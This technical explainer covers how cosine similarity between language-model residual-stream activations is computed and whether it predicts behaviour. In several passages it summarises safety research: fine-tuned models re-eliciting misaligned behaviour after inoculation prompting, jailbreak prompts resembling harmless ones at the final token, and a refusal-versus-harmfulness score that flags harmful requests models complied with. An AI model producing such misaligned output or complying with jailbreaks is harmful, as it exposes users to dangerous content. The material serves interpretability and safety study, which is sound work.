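# Cosine similarity of residual-stream activations at a fixed layer, and how well it predicts model behaviour

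## Activations, cosines and what counts as behaviour

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers use it to compare a language model's internal states. They run the model on two inputs, record the vector it computes for each at a chosen layer, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They often read a value near 1 as a sign that the model processes the two inputs similarly. Whether its outputs will also be similar has to be tested separately.

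### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text by predicting one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser splits the prompt "The soup is too" into tokens, probably four, and the model looks each one up in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each embedding has 4,096 numbers and the network has 32 layers.

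Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next from a point of view that they credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running vector, which starts as the embedding. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions, so that the vector at "too" can come to carry something about soup. The MLP block (also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block overwrites the running vector. Each adds its output to it:

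$$x^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(x_{l-1})), \qquad x_l = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x^{\text{mid}}))$$

The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value $x_l$ at one position after layer $l$ is an activation, or hidden state. A 32-layer model therefore yields 32 activations for every token of the prompt. Comparing two inputs "at a fixed layer" means using the same $l$ for both.

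The "norm" in the formula is a rescaling step that modern models apply to the input of each block, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Two versions are common. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both give the block a vector of standard size without changing the length of the residual stream itself.

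After the last layer, the model normalises the activations once more and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, as the equations in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, "hot" and "salty" get most of the probability, and all other tokens share the small remainder. The prediction comes from the final position alone. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole prompt. Many studies therefore take their activations there, though others average over a response. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

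Some recent models do not have a single residual stream that sums the layers' outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a series of models that widen the residual stream into several parallel streams that the network mixes as it goes, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi team, replaces the plain running sum with a weighted choice among the outputs of earlier layers. These models have no single obvious vector at each position and layer to take a cosine of. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Most of the experiments on cosine and behaviour used ordinary single-stream models, and it would be rash to assume their numbers hold for these designs.

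### The formula, and why researchers use it

For two vectors $a$ and $b$ with the same number of entries, the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The vectors $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$ have a dot product of $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and are both of length 5, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. If $b$ becomes ten times longer, $(40, 30)$, the dot product and the length of $b$ both grow tenfold. The cosine is still 0.96, although the distance between the two points has grown from about 1.4 to about 45. The cosine does not depend on length, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

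Cosine similarity ignores the length of an activation, and the normalisation step is one reason to accept that loss. Doubling every entry of an activation leaves the next block's input practically unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the doubling out. Leaving aside the learned gains, the squared distance between two RMS-normalised vectors with $d$ entries is exactly $2d(1 - \cos)$, so the cosine determines how far apart two inputs to a block are. The argument is strongest at the final layer, where two activations with a cosine of exactly 1 give the same next-token probabilities, whatever their lengths. It is weaker at earlier layers because each block adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and adding the same vector changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. The argument gives no guarantee about the output when the cosine is 0.98 rather than 1.

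The other reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reviews considerable work supporting it. The classic evidence, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, is that the representation of "men" minus that of "women" roughly equals that of "king" minus that of "queen", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. If an activation is approximately a sum of such concept directions, two activations with the same concepts in the same proportions will point the same way and have a high cosine.

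Evidence that concepts are linearly readable from activations is not by itself evidence that the cosines between those activations are meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. This matters for the cosine because rotating the whole space preserves every cosine, but stretching it along one axis does not, even though any concept that was linearly readable before the stretch remains so afterwards. A feature also need not be a single direction. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) describe how a feature might occupy a curved surface, and argue that the cosine may still encode distances along it.

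### Three uses of the same formula

Papers report cosines between quite different kinds of vector pairs, and readers can easily apply a finding about one kind to another by mistake.

This report is about the cosine between two activations at the same layer of the same model. For example, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, feed Llama 2-7B a word such as "table" once as a single token and once artificially split into "ta" and "ble". They compute the cosine between the two activations at the word's last token, at layer 30 (the second to last of 32 layers, counting from 0). A high value means the model has rebuilt the word from its fragments.

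Other studies compare two directions, each usually a difference between averages. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) subtract a model's average activation when playing various roles from its average activation as the default assistant to get the Assistant Axis. They also use a separate statistical method to compute the main axis of variation among the roles. The cosine between the two axes is above 0.60 at every layer in all three of their models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. This agreement between two ways of finding a direction is reassuring, but it does not show that any two prompts put the model in similar states.

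Subtracting the average from a set of activations can greatly change the cosines between them. For example, the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of $99/101$, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of −1. Steering directions, the vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's output, are often differences between activations, so a cosine threshold that makes sense for them is not useful for raw activations.

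A third group of papers takes the cosine between one input's activations at different layers, which measures how much the layers change that input's representation rather than how similar two inputs are. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, do this for adjacent layers of the Pythia models, after subtracting the dataset average at each layer. They interpret a cosine of 1 to mean that the intervening layer left the information at that position unchanged, while a cosine of 0 means that the vectors before and after the layer are perpendicular. The average cosine rose with model size.

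Cross-layer cosines have also done poorly in at least one test, though this is not evidence against same-layer cosines. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures reasoning effort by the gap between a model's intermediate and final layers. When the gap was calculated as the cosine between hidden states, the measure's correlations were 0.633 on one set of competition mathematics problems and only 0.172 on another. The correlations were substantially stronger and more stable when the gap was calculated as a difference between predicted token distributions.

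### Behaviour at two ranges

"Behaviour" can mean the model's next token or everything it goes on to write, and a cosine might predict one but not the other.

At the short range, behaviour is the probability distribution over the next token. The usual way to compare two such distributions, $p$ and $q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

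The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ assigns lower probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. It is not symmetric, so some papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their average. A cruder measure is top-1 agreement, the share of cases where both distributions have the same most likely token.

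KL divergence and top-token agreement can give conflicting results. In a vocabulary of two tokens, if $p$ is 51% to 49% and $q$ is 49% to 51%, the top token differs but the divergence is under 0.001 (with natural logarithms). If $q$ is instead 99% to 1%, the top token is the same but the divergence is about 1.57, or 0.62 in the other direction. Busigin and Pinter give a sense of the scale in a real model by splitting the word "advanced" in two ways. Splitting it into "ad" and "vanced" gives a next-token distribution with a KL divergence of only 0.05 from that of the intact word, with continuations like "technology". Splitting it into "advance" and "d" leads the model to predict "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word.

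Measures based on the next-token distribution are popular partly because they take little compute. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the next-token distribution because generating full responses for every layer and sample would have taken too much compute. But developers and users usually care about the full response. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small initial difference can fade out or lead to a very different response.

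At this longer range, behaviour is normally measured as the rate at which responses show some trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice, with a system prompt in every example that told the model it was a malicious assistant. This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt so that it doesn't appear without it. To see when the behaviour came back, they sampled 50 responses per question under various system prompts and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, score each response for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average misalignment rate was 1.2% with an empty system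 prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one.

A rate like this depends on the judge and the cut-offs. A response that scores 31 for alignment isn't counted, and a prompt that makes the model produce gibberish will look safe. Researchers can do without a judge when the trait is simple. In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues measured whether models wrote in capitals, and counted a response if at least 80% of its alphabetic tokens were in upper case and it had at least five such tokens.

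### Correlations, probes and patches

Most studies relate cosines to behaviour with a Spearman correlation, which ranks the values on each side and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If three prompts have cosines of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 with some reference, and produce a trait in 1%, 2% and 60% of responses, the Spearman correlation is 1. It shows that a higher cosine goes with more of the trait, but not how much more or where the jump comes.

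When the outcome is yes or no, papers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Busigin and Pinter average the early-layer activations of words that the model later reconstructs well, subtract the average for words that it reconstructs badly, and score new activations by their projection onto the resulting direction. For isolated words, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94. When they shuffled the labels, which checks whether the procedure is just finding a pattern in noise, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, close to chance. Unlike a cosine between two whole activations, a probe can measure one property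 and ignore the rest of the vector.

Activation patching tests causes, whereas correlations and probes show only associations. Researchers run the model on one input, replace an internal vector with the corresponding one from another run, and let the computation finish. Busigin and Pinter took pairs such as "po" + "or", which Llama 2-7B reassembles well, and "err" + "or", which it does not. Copying a single attention output at layer 1 from the good run into the bad one moved the late activation an average of 53% of the way towards the good run's word. They measured this with a cosine, so the result is direct evidence of how the representation forms but only indirect evidence of what the model outputs. Peng and colleagues measure the effect of their patches on behaviour directly, using the KL divergence between the original and patched next-token distributions.

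## Computing the cosine from the last token or from a response average

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the system prompt "You are a pirate" changes a model's internal state when a user asks how to boil an egg. They run the question once with that system prompt and once with "You are a helpful assistant", and compare the activations at layer 16. Each run yields one activation per token, often a hundred or more, so they have to choose which ones to compare. Most studies use either the activation at the last token of the prompt or the average over the response tokens. These can give quite different cosines for the same pair of runs, because the last prompt token is processed before the model has written anything, while the average covers the text it goes on to write.

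### The procedure

1. Put each conversation into the model's chat template, the fixed extra tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Finish with the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so that the model's next prediction is the first token of its response.
2. Run the model on the result. For a response average, let the model generate a response, or supply one.
3. Record the residual stream after layer $l$, once the attention and MLP blocks of that layer have both added their outputs.
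4. Select the token positions, and average the activations there if there is more than one.
5. Do the same for the other conversation at the same layer, and take the cosine of the two vectors.

Write $x_{l,t}$ for the activation at position $t$ after layer $l$. If the prompt $p$ has $n$ tokens, template included, and the response $r$ has $m$ tokens, the last-token activation and the response-mean activation are

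$$a_l^{\text{last}}(p) = x_{l,n}, \qquad a_l^{\text{resp}}(p,r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m} x_{l,t}$$

The activation at the last prompt token is part of the computation that selects the first response token. The response mean starts at the next position, where that first token is already part of the model's input.

The prompt mean, which averages over positions 1 to $n$, and the last-response-token activation, $x_{l,n+m}$, are less common choices. In *Persona Matters*, a study of steering in educational tasks, Wu and Henriksson (2026) compute the prompt mean, the last prompt token and the response mean, but use only the response mean. Their stated reason is that it matches their code, not that it did better in a test. Other work on persona vectors, the directions that represent character traits, also uses the response mean. For example, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026)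 applies it to 53 traits.

### Common errors

Layer numbers are easy to confuse because a 32-layer model has 33 vectors at each position, the embedding and the output of every layer. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns them as one list with the embedding at index 0, so index 16 holds the output of the sixteenth layer, which is layer 15 if layers are counted from 0. Taking both activations from the same wrong index may do little harm. The mistake matters more when one of them is a reference vector saved under the other numbering, because the cosine then reflects a difference between layers as well as a difference between inputs.

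As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, the number of template tokens differs from model to model, so "the fourth token from the end" can be a different token in another model. Template tokens can also differ between two conditions in the same model. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the researcher gives none, so a condition labelled "no system prompt" may contain one. Qwen3's template inserts an empty thinking block when the user turns the model's reasoning off. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the response therefore starts after that block. Otherwise, every average would include the same few extra tokens.

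Padding can also cause the wrong token to be selected. To process several prompts at once, software fills up the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these go at the end, the last position is a dummy token for every prompt except the longest. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which studies whether models can tell a test from real use, reports that fixed positions frequently landed on padding or on the end-of-sequence token. The fix was to locate the closing parenthesis of the multiple-choice answer separately for each model. A simple check is to print the token at every selected position before computing anything.

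Differences in response length affect only the response average. The model's activations drift as it writes, so an average over 20 tokens and one over 500 can differ even if nothing else does. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that in steered models, the cosine between the activations and the active steering vector tended to rise over the generated text, while the cosine with vectors not used for steering stayed around zero or below. A longer response would therefore have a higher average cosine at the same steering strength.

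Averages over fewer tokens also contain less information. *PRISM* (2026) trains a system to read a model's activations and report which instructions the model had received. Its coverage of the instructions was 0.528 when it read the last 16 response tokens and 0.767 when it read the last 128. Coverage also varied with the position of the 128 tokens. It was highest for the first window and ranged from 0.664 to 0.710 for later ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging the same number of tokens from every response, but this excludes responses that are too short.

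When a condition has many responses, averaging the activations within each response and then across responses gives every response equal weight. Averaging over all tokens at once instead gives a 500-token response 25 times the weight of a 20-token one.

### Pairs, reference vectors and the order of averaging

One pair of prompts says little about a system prompt in general, so most studies run many questions and combine the results. Kwon and colleagues, who looked for system prompts that bring a suppressed behaviour back, did this in two ways. Both use the last-token activation. Let $a(A,q)$ be that activation for question $q$ under system prompt $A$, at the chosen layer. The first design pairs runs on the same question:

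$$S^{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(a(A,q),\,a(B,q)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the system prompt under test and $B$ is the inoculation prompt, the one that the model saw during fine-tuning. The second design compares every activation with one reference vector $\mu$:

$$S^{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(a(A,q),\,\mu\big)$$

In their case $\mu$ is the average last-token activation over all the fine-tuning examples, each with the inoculation prompt in place.

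Pairing removes much of the influence of the question, since both activations come from the same one. But it needs a counterpart for every input, which a researcher monitoring real conversations will not have. A reference vector works on any input, but it also reflects the topics of the examples used to build it. If those examples were all about medicine, a system prompt that mentions doctors might score high for that reason alone. Kwon and colleagues tested every system prompt on the same questions, so differences in score between prompts cannot come from the questions, though they could still come from the prompts' topics. They also measured behaviour on a separate set of questions, so that the cosine and behaviour scores could not agree merely because they used the same questions.

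In both formulas the cosine comes first and the averaging second. The reverse order can give a completely different answer. Suppose the activations for two questions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ under the first system prompt, and $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ under the second:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Question 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
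| Average | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Every pair is perpendicular, yet the averages are identical. The system prompt changes the second coordinate a lot on each question, but the changes go in opposite directions and cancel in the average. The cosine of the means measures whether two conditions differ in the same way across questions, while the mean of the cosines measures how much they differ on a typical question.

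The cosine between averages can also be lower than the paired cosines, because averaging gives long vectors more weight. If the first prompt gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,10)$ and the second gives $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both paired cosines are 1. The averages are $(0.5,5)$ and $(5,0.5)$, with a cosine of about 0.2.

With a single reference vector the relation is exact. Scale each activation to length 1 and call the average of the results $\bar u$. Then

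$$S^{\text{ref}} = \|\bar u\|\,\cos(\bar u, \mu)$$

The length of $\bar u$ is 1 if all the activations point the same way, and it shrinks as their directions spread out. Two system prompts whose average directions are equally close to the reference can therefore get different scores if the activations under one vary more in direction from question to question.

Steering directions do not have this problem. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, subtract the activation of a selfish response from that of an altruistic one for each pair, then average the differences. Averaging each group first and then subtracting would give the same vector. Someone used to steering directions might wrongly assume that the order does not matter for cosines either.

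### What the last prompt token can hold

Under causal attention, no position can attend to later ones, so only the last prompt token has access to the whole prompt. Kwon and colleagues chose this token for that reason and because it comes before any of the behaviour. A correlation between its activation and the response is a forecast of the response, since the response cannot have influenced the activation.

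Still, information that never reached the last prompt token can shape the response, because the model attends to the entire prompt again when it writes each later token. The case for using the last token is strongest when predicting only the next token. In two synthetic tasks, *Reason to Rote* (2025) used activation patching to compare prompt positions and found that the last one had the greatest influence on the first answer token.

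"Last token" can mean either the last token the user wrote or the last token of the template that follows it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the template tokens matter a lot for refusal, even though they are the same for every prompt. They gave three chat models harmful requests with and without the template tokens that normally follow the request. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B.

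They then used cosines to find out what each position holds. At every layer they computed two reference vectors, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it accepted. They scored a new activation $h$ by the difference

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. The model's errors help distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests mostly scored positive and the refused harmless requests mostly scored negative. At the last template token the pattern reversed, though in Llama 2 only in later layers. So with the same formula, prompts and model, the score tracked harmfulness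 at the last request token and refusal a few tokens later.

A causal test supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering with the direction found at the last token of the request made the model answer "Certainly" about harmless requests. Steering with the direction found at the last template token generally left the answer at "No", which suggests that this direction only made the model more inclined to refuse.

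The last template token therefore looks like the better position for predicting refusal, but similarity there is easy to misread. Several earlier studies found that jailbreak prompts (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) resemble harmless ones at the final token. Zhao and colleagues point out that this may just be because the model accepts both.

The earlier position is useful for a different purpose, detecting harmful requests that the model has complied with. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score there over all layers and used it to flag such requests. In Qwen2 it caught 75% of those that used persuasive rephrasing, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, but 53.5% of those hidden in jailbreak templates, against 91.4%. The requests it caught were scored as harmful even though the model complied with them, so the score would be a poor predictor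 of behaviour.

All of this evidence comes from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of behaviour, but the choice of template token seems to matter more widely. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared steering vectors for 512 concepts, taken at four template tokens at the end of the prompt: the marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a newline. It reports that the choice of token can have an enormous impact on how well steering works. This result is about steering, not cosines, but activations that steer so differently would probably also give different similarities.

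Without a template, the last token is whatever the user typed last. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, ran 450 questions through Llama 3.1 8B without a template, once with the final question mark and once without. For each version, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of different questions. Across the layers, this average fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the question mark and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it.

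Liu and colleagues conclude that cosines are unstable under trivial changes of format. The two curves start at different values because prompts that all end in a question mark have the same embedding at that position, while prompts that end in different words have unrelated ones. The curves end at about the same value, so the instability is mostly in the earlier layers. A chat template avoids the problem because every prompt then ends in the same template token, but it also makes last-token cosines close to 1 in the first few layers, whatever the prompts contain.

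### What a response average contains

Every response token has access to the whole prompt and the response so far, so an average over these tokens' activations contains a lot of information, but much of it is about the response itself. If two prompts both lead to refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but", their response averages will be similar partly because the words are the same. A high cosine then describes what the model did, and a much simpler comparison of the two texts might have shown the same similarity.

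Lu and colleagues describe in the most detail what goes into such an average. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions meant to bring out differences in character, for instance what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. The model gave one response to each combination of system prompt and question, or 1,200 per role. GPT-4.1-mini then graded whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. Lu and colleagues dropped the responses that didn't play the role and treated the other two groups separately, keeping a group if it had at least ten responses. The role vector is the average of the residual stream over all response tokens, mostly at the middle layer. For the default assistant, they ran the same questions under four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt,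 which again gave 1,200 responses.

They averaged first, then took the cosine between the default assistant's average and each role vector. In all three models, "generalist" was among the most similar roles. "Fool", "zealot" and "narcissist" were among the least similar in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, while "pirate", "poet" and "leviathan" were near the bottom in Qwen 3 32B. These rankings are sensible, which is some evidence that the cosine of two response means tracks character when the means are taken over enough data.

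Using the same 240 questions for every role should keep differences in topic from affecting the comparison, but filtering the responses weakens this control. If the model plays a role only on certain questions, that role's average covers only those questions, and with a minimum of ten responses out of 1,200, they could be quite unrepresentative. Sun and Zhang avoid this by keeping a question only if the altruistic response scores at least 50 out of 100 for altruism and the selfish one scores below 50, so both sets of responses cover the same questions.

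Topic and wording probably make up most of a response's average activation. Lu and colleagues found that the directions separating a model's roles accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation among 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, depending on the model. They think the rest likely reflects the content and syntax of the response. The cosine between a single pair of responses on different topics therefore probably won't reveal much about character.

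### Evidence on averaging over tokens

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the options directly. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it generate 128 tokens for each. They reduced the final-layer activations for each caption to one vector, clipped extreme entries, and computed the cosine between every pair of vectors. They then checked how well the pattern of cosines matched the pattern of similarities among the corresponding images, as represented by a vision model. If two pictures look alike, their captions should have a high cosine.

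The average over all generated tokens matched the images better than any single generated token did, including the last. Its alignment score was 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt, which did no better than one of the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Causal attention explains this fairly well. Every generated token can attend to the full prompt, but the first word of the prompt can't attend to the words after it, so including it dilutes the prompt average.

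Averaging reduces noise, which might raise the score by itself. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averages. The averages without noise did better than the noisy versions when the captions were paired with the correct images, but not when the images were shuffled among the captions, so noise reduction can't be the whole explanation. They found similar benefits from combining different parts of the response on mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins.

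These results show that cosines between response means reflect what a prompt is about better than cosines at single tokens do, but they don't measure how well either predicts behaviour. A vector that captures the scene in a caption especially well may contain mostly irrelevant information for predicting whether the model is about to refuse.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. Its steering vectors for languages worked better when built from averages over tokens than from last tokens. The paper attributes this to language being a property of the whole text, while the last token may be a punctuation mark with little language-specific information. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that refusal is concentrated at a particular token, so the best position probably depends on the property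 being studied.

The response mean is available too late to serve as a warning, but it may be predictable. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains models to forecast an answer's activations from the prompt's. Classifiers trained on real answer activations are then applied to the forecasts to detect behaviours such as deception. These classifiers did better on forecasts from a small neural network than classifiers that read the prompt's activations directly did, in all four groups tested, though some of the gains were small. The network read a summary of the whole prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the last token alone can predict.

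### Holding the response fixed

Researchers can keep differences in wording from affecting response averages by giving the model the same response under both prompts. They do this with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a finished response as input instead of letting it generate one. Sun and Zhang also use teacher forcing, but with altruistic responses in one condition and selfish ones in the other, so the wording still differs.

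*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes care to compute response averages over identical text. The model first writes one response to each user prompt under a neutral system prompt, always choosing the most likely token. It is then run on that response twice, once after a system prompt that describes one persona and once after a system prompt that describes the opposite. At each of several middle layers, the activations are averaged over the response tokens, separately for each run. An automatic check confirms that the response tokens are identical in every pair. The system prompts usually differ in length, which shifts the positions of all later tokens, so the study also records the difference in length.

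Any difference between the two averages must then come from the system prompts, because the response is the same both times. Averaging over the same words also tends to make the cosine higher than it would be for freely written responses, so values from the two designs are not comparable.

The drawback is that the model may be reading words it would never have written under either prompt. For example, a model prompted to be a pirate may be measured on a polite, neutral answer about eggs. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on how much this matters. They had Qwen3-14B read text by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, which in one case placed an Irish power station in Canada. Averaging over more tokens at first improved the match with the images and then made it worse, which did not happen with Qwen3's own text. But OLMo3 did better on Qwen3's text than on its own. Text from another source can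 evidently improve or worsen a response mean, and in a teacher-forced comparison this affects both averages.

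## Why unrelated activations can already have a high cosine

In some models, all activations at a given layer point partly in the same direction, a tendency called anisotropy. As a result, the activations for a recipe for boiled eggs and an article about a naval battle can have a cosine of about 0.9. This makes a cosine hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated inputs in the same model, at the same layer and token position.

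### A shared mean

Suppose every activation at a layer is the sum of a vector $\mathbf{m}$, the same for all inputs, and a part that depends on the input. Let $m$ be the length of the shared vector and $s$ the typical length of the other part. For two inputs with activations $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{v}$, the dot product is

$$(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{v}) = m^2 + \mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

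Independent directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differ from zero by only about 0.016. If the inputs are unrelated, the last three terms are therefore close to zero, and both activations have a length of about $\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$. Their cosine is

$$U \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With $m=3$ and $s=1$, the activations of unrelated inputs have a cosine of $9/10 = 0.90$. If the input-dependent parts instead have a cosine of $c$, then $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} = s^2c$ and the full cosine is $U + (1-U)c$. This gives 0.95 for $c = 0.5$, and 0.80 when the input-dependent parts point in opposite directions ($c = -1$). Subtracting $\mathbf{m}$ from both activations, called mean-centring, reduces the 0.90 to 0 and the 0.95 to 0.5.

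The example's numbers are realistic. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines last-token activations for 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and political party. Their mean is 0.950 times as long as a typical activation, close to the example's ratio of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.949. At layer 17, the median cosine between two groups was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.73. Some of the shared mean probably comes from the inputs all being about demographic groups, so more varied prompts might have lower cosines.

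*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each token in the vocabulary and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the typical distance was about 0.8 times the length of the centre in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, it was 0.6 to 0.7 times. Substituting these ratios for $s/m$ in the formula gives cosines of roughly 0.61 for GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.92 for its last layer, and 0.67 to 0.74 for Gemma-2's deeper layers. Individual activations vary more than averages do, so the cosines between them should be somewhat lower.

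The reason models develop a shared mean is less clear. One earlier explanation is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors for rare tokens in one direction, and the other representations drift with them. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured models that read characters or bytes, which should largely avoid the problem of rare tokens, and found substantial anisotropy there too. Most of the speech and vision transformers they tried also had it. They suggest that the attention mechanism is responsible, because drift in the vectors it compares helps it focus sharply on a few tokens.

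Godey and colleagues also checked whether layers with a longer mean activation had higher average cosines. They did in many models but not all, which Godey and colleagues take as evidence that a shared drift can't explain every case. This test is limited because the formula depends on the ratio of $m$ to $s$, not on $m$ alone. A layer with $m=6$ and $s=2$ has a mean twice as long as in the example but the same baseline of 0.90.

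### A few very large entries

A handful of the vector's entries can supply most of the shared mean. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that almost any two words had nearly identical directions in GPT-2's final layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the dimensions responsible. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, so dimension $i$ contributes

$$\frac{a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

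They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 dimensions each. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine was 0.885. One dimension contributed 76% of it, and the top three together contributed 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.981.

A single large entry can produce a high cosine. In XLNet's final layer, for example, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that entry were exactly 180 in every activation and the other 767 were independent, the formula would give $32{,}400/(32{,}400+455)$, or about 0.99.

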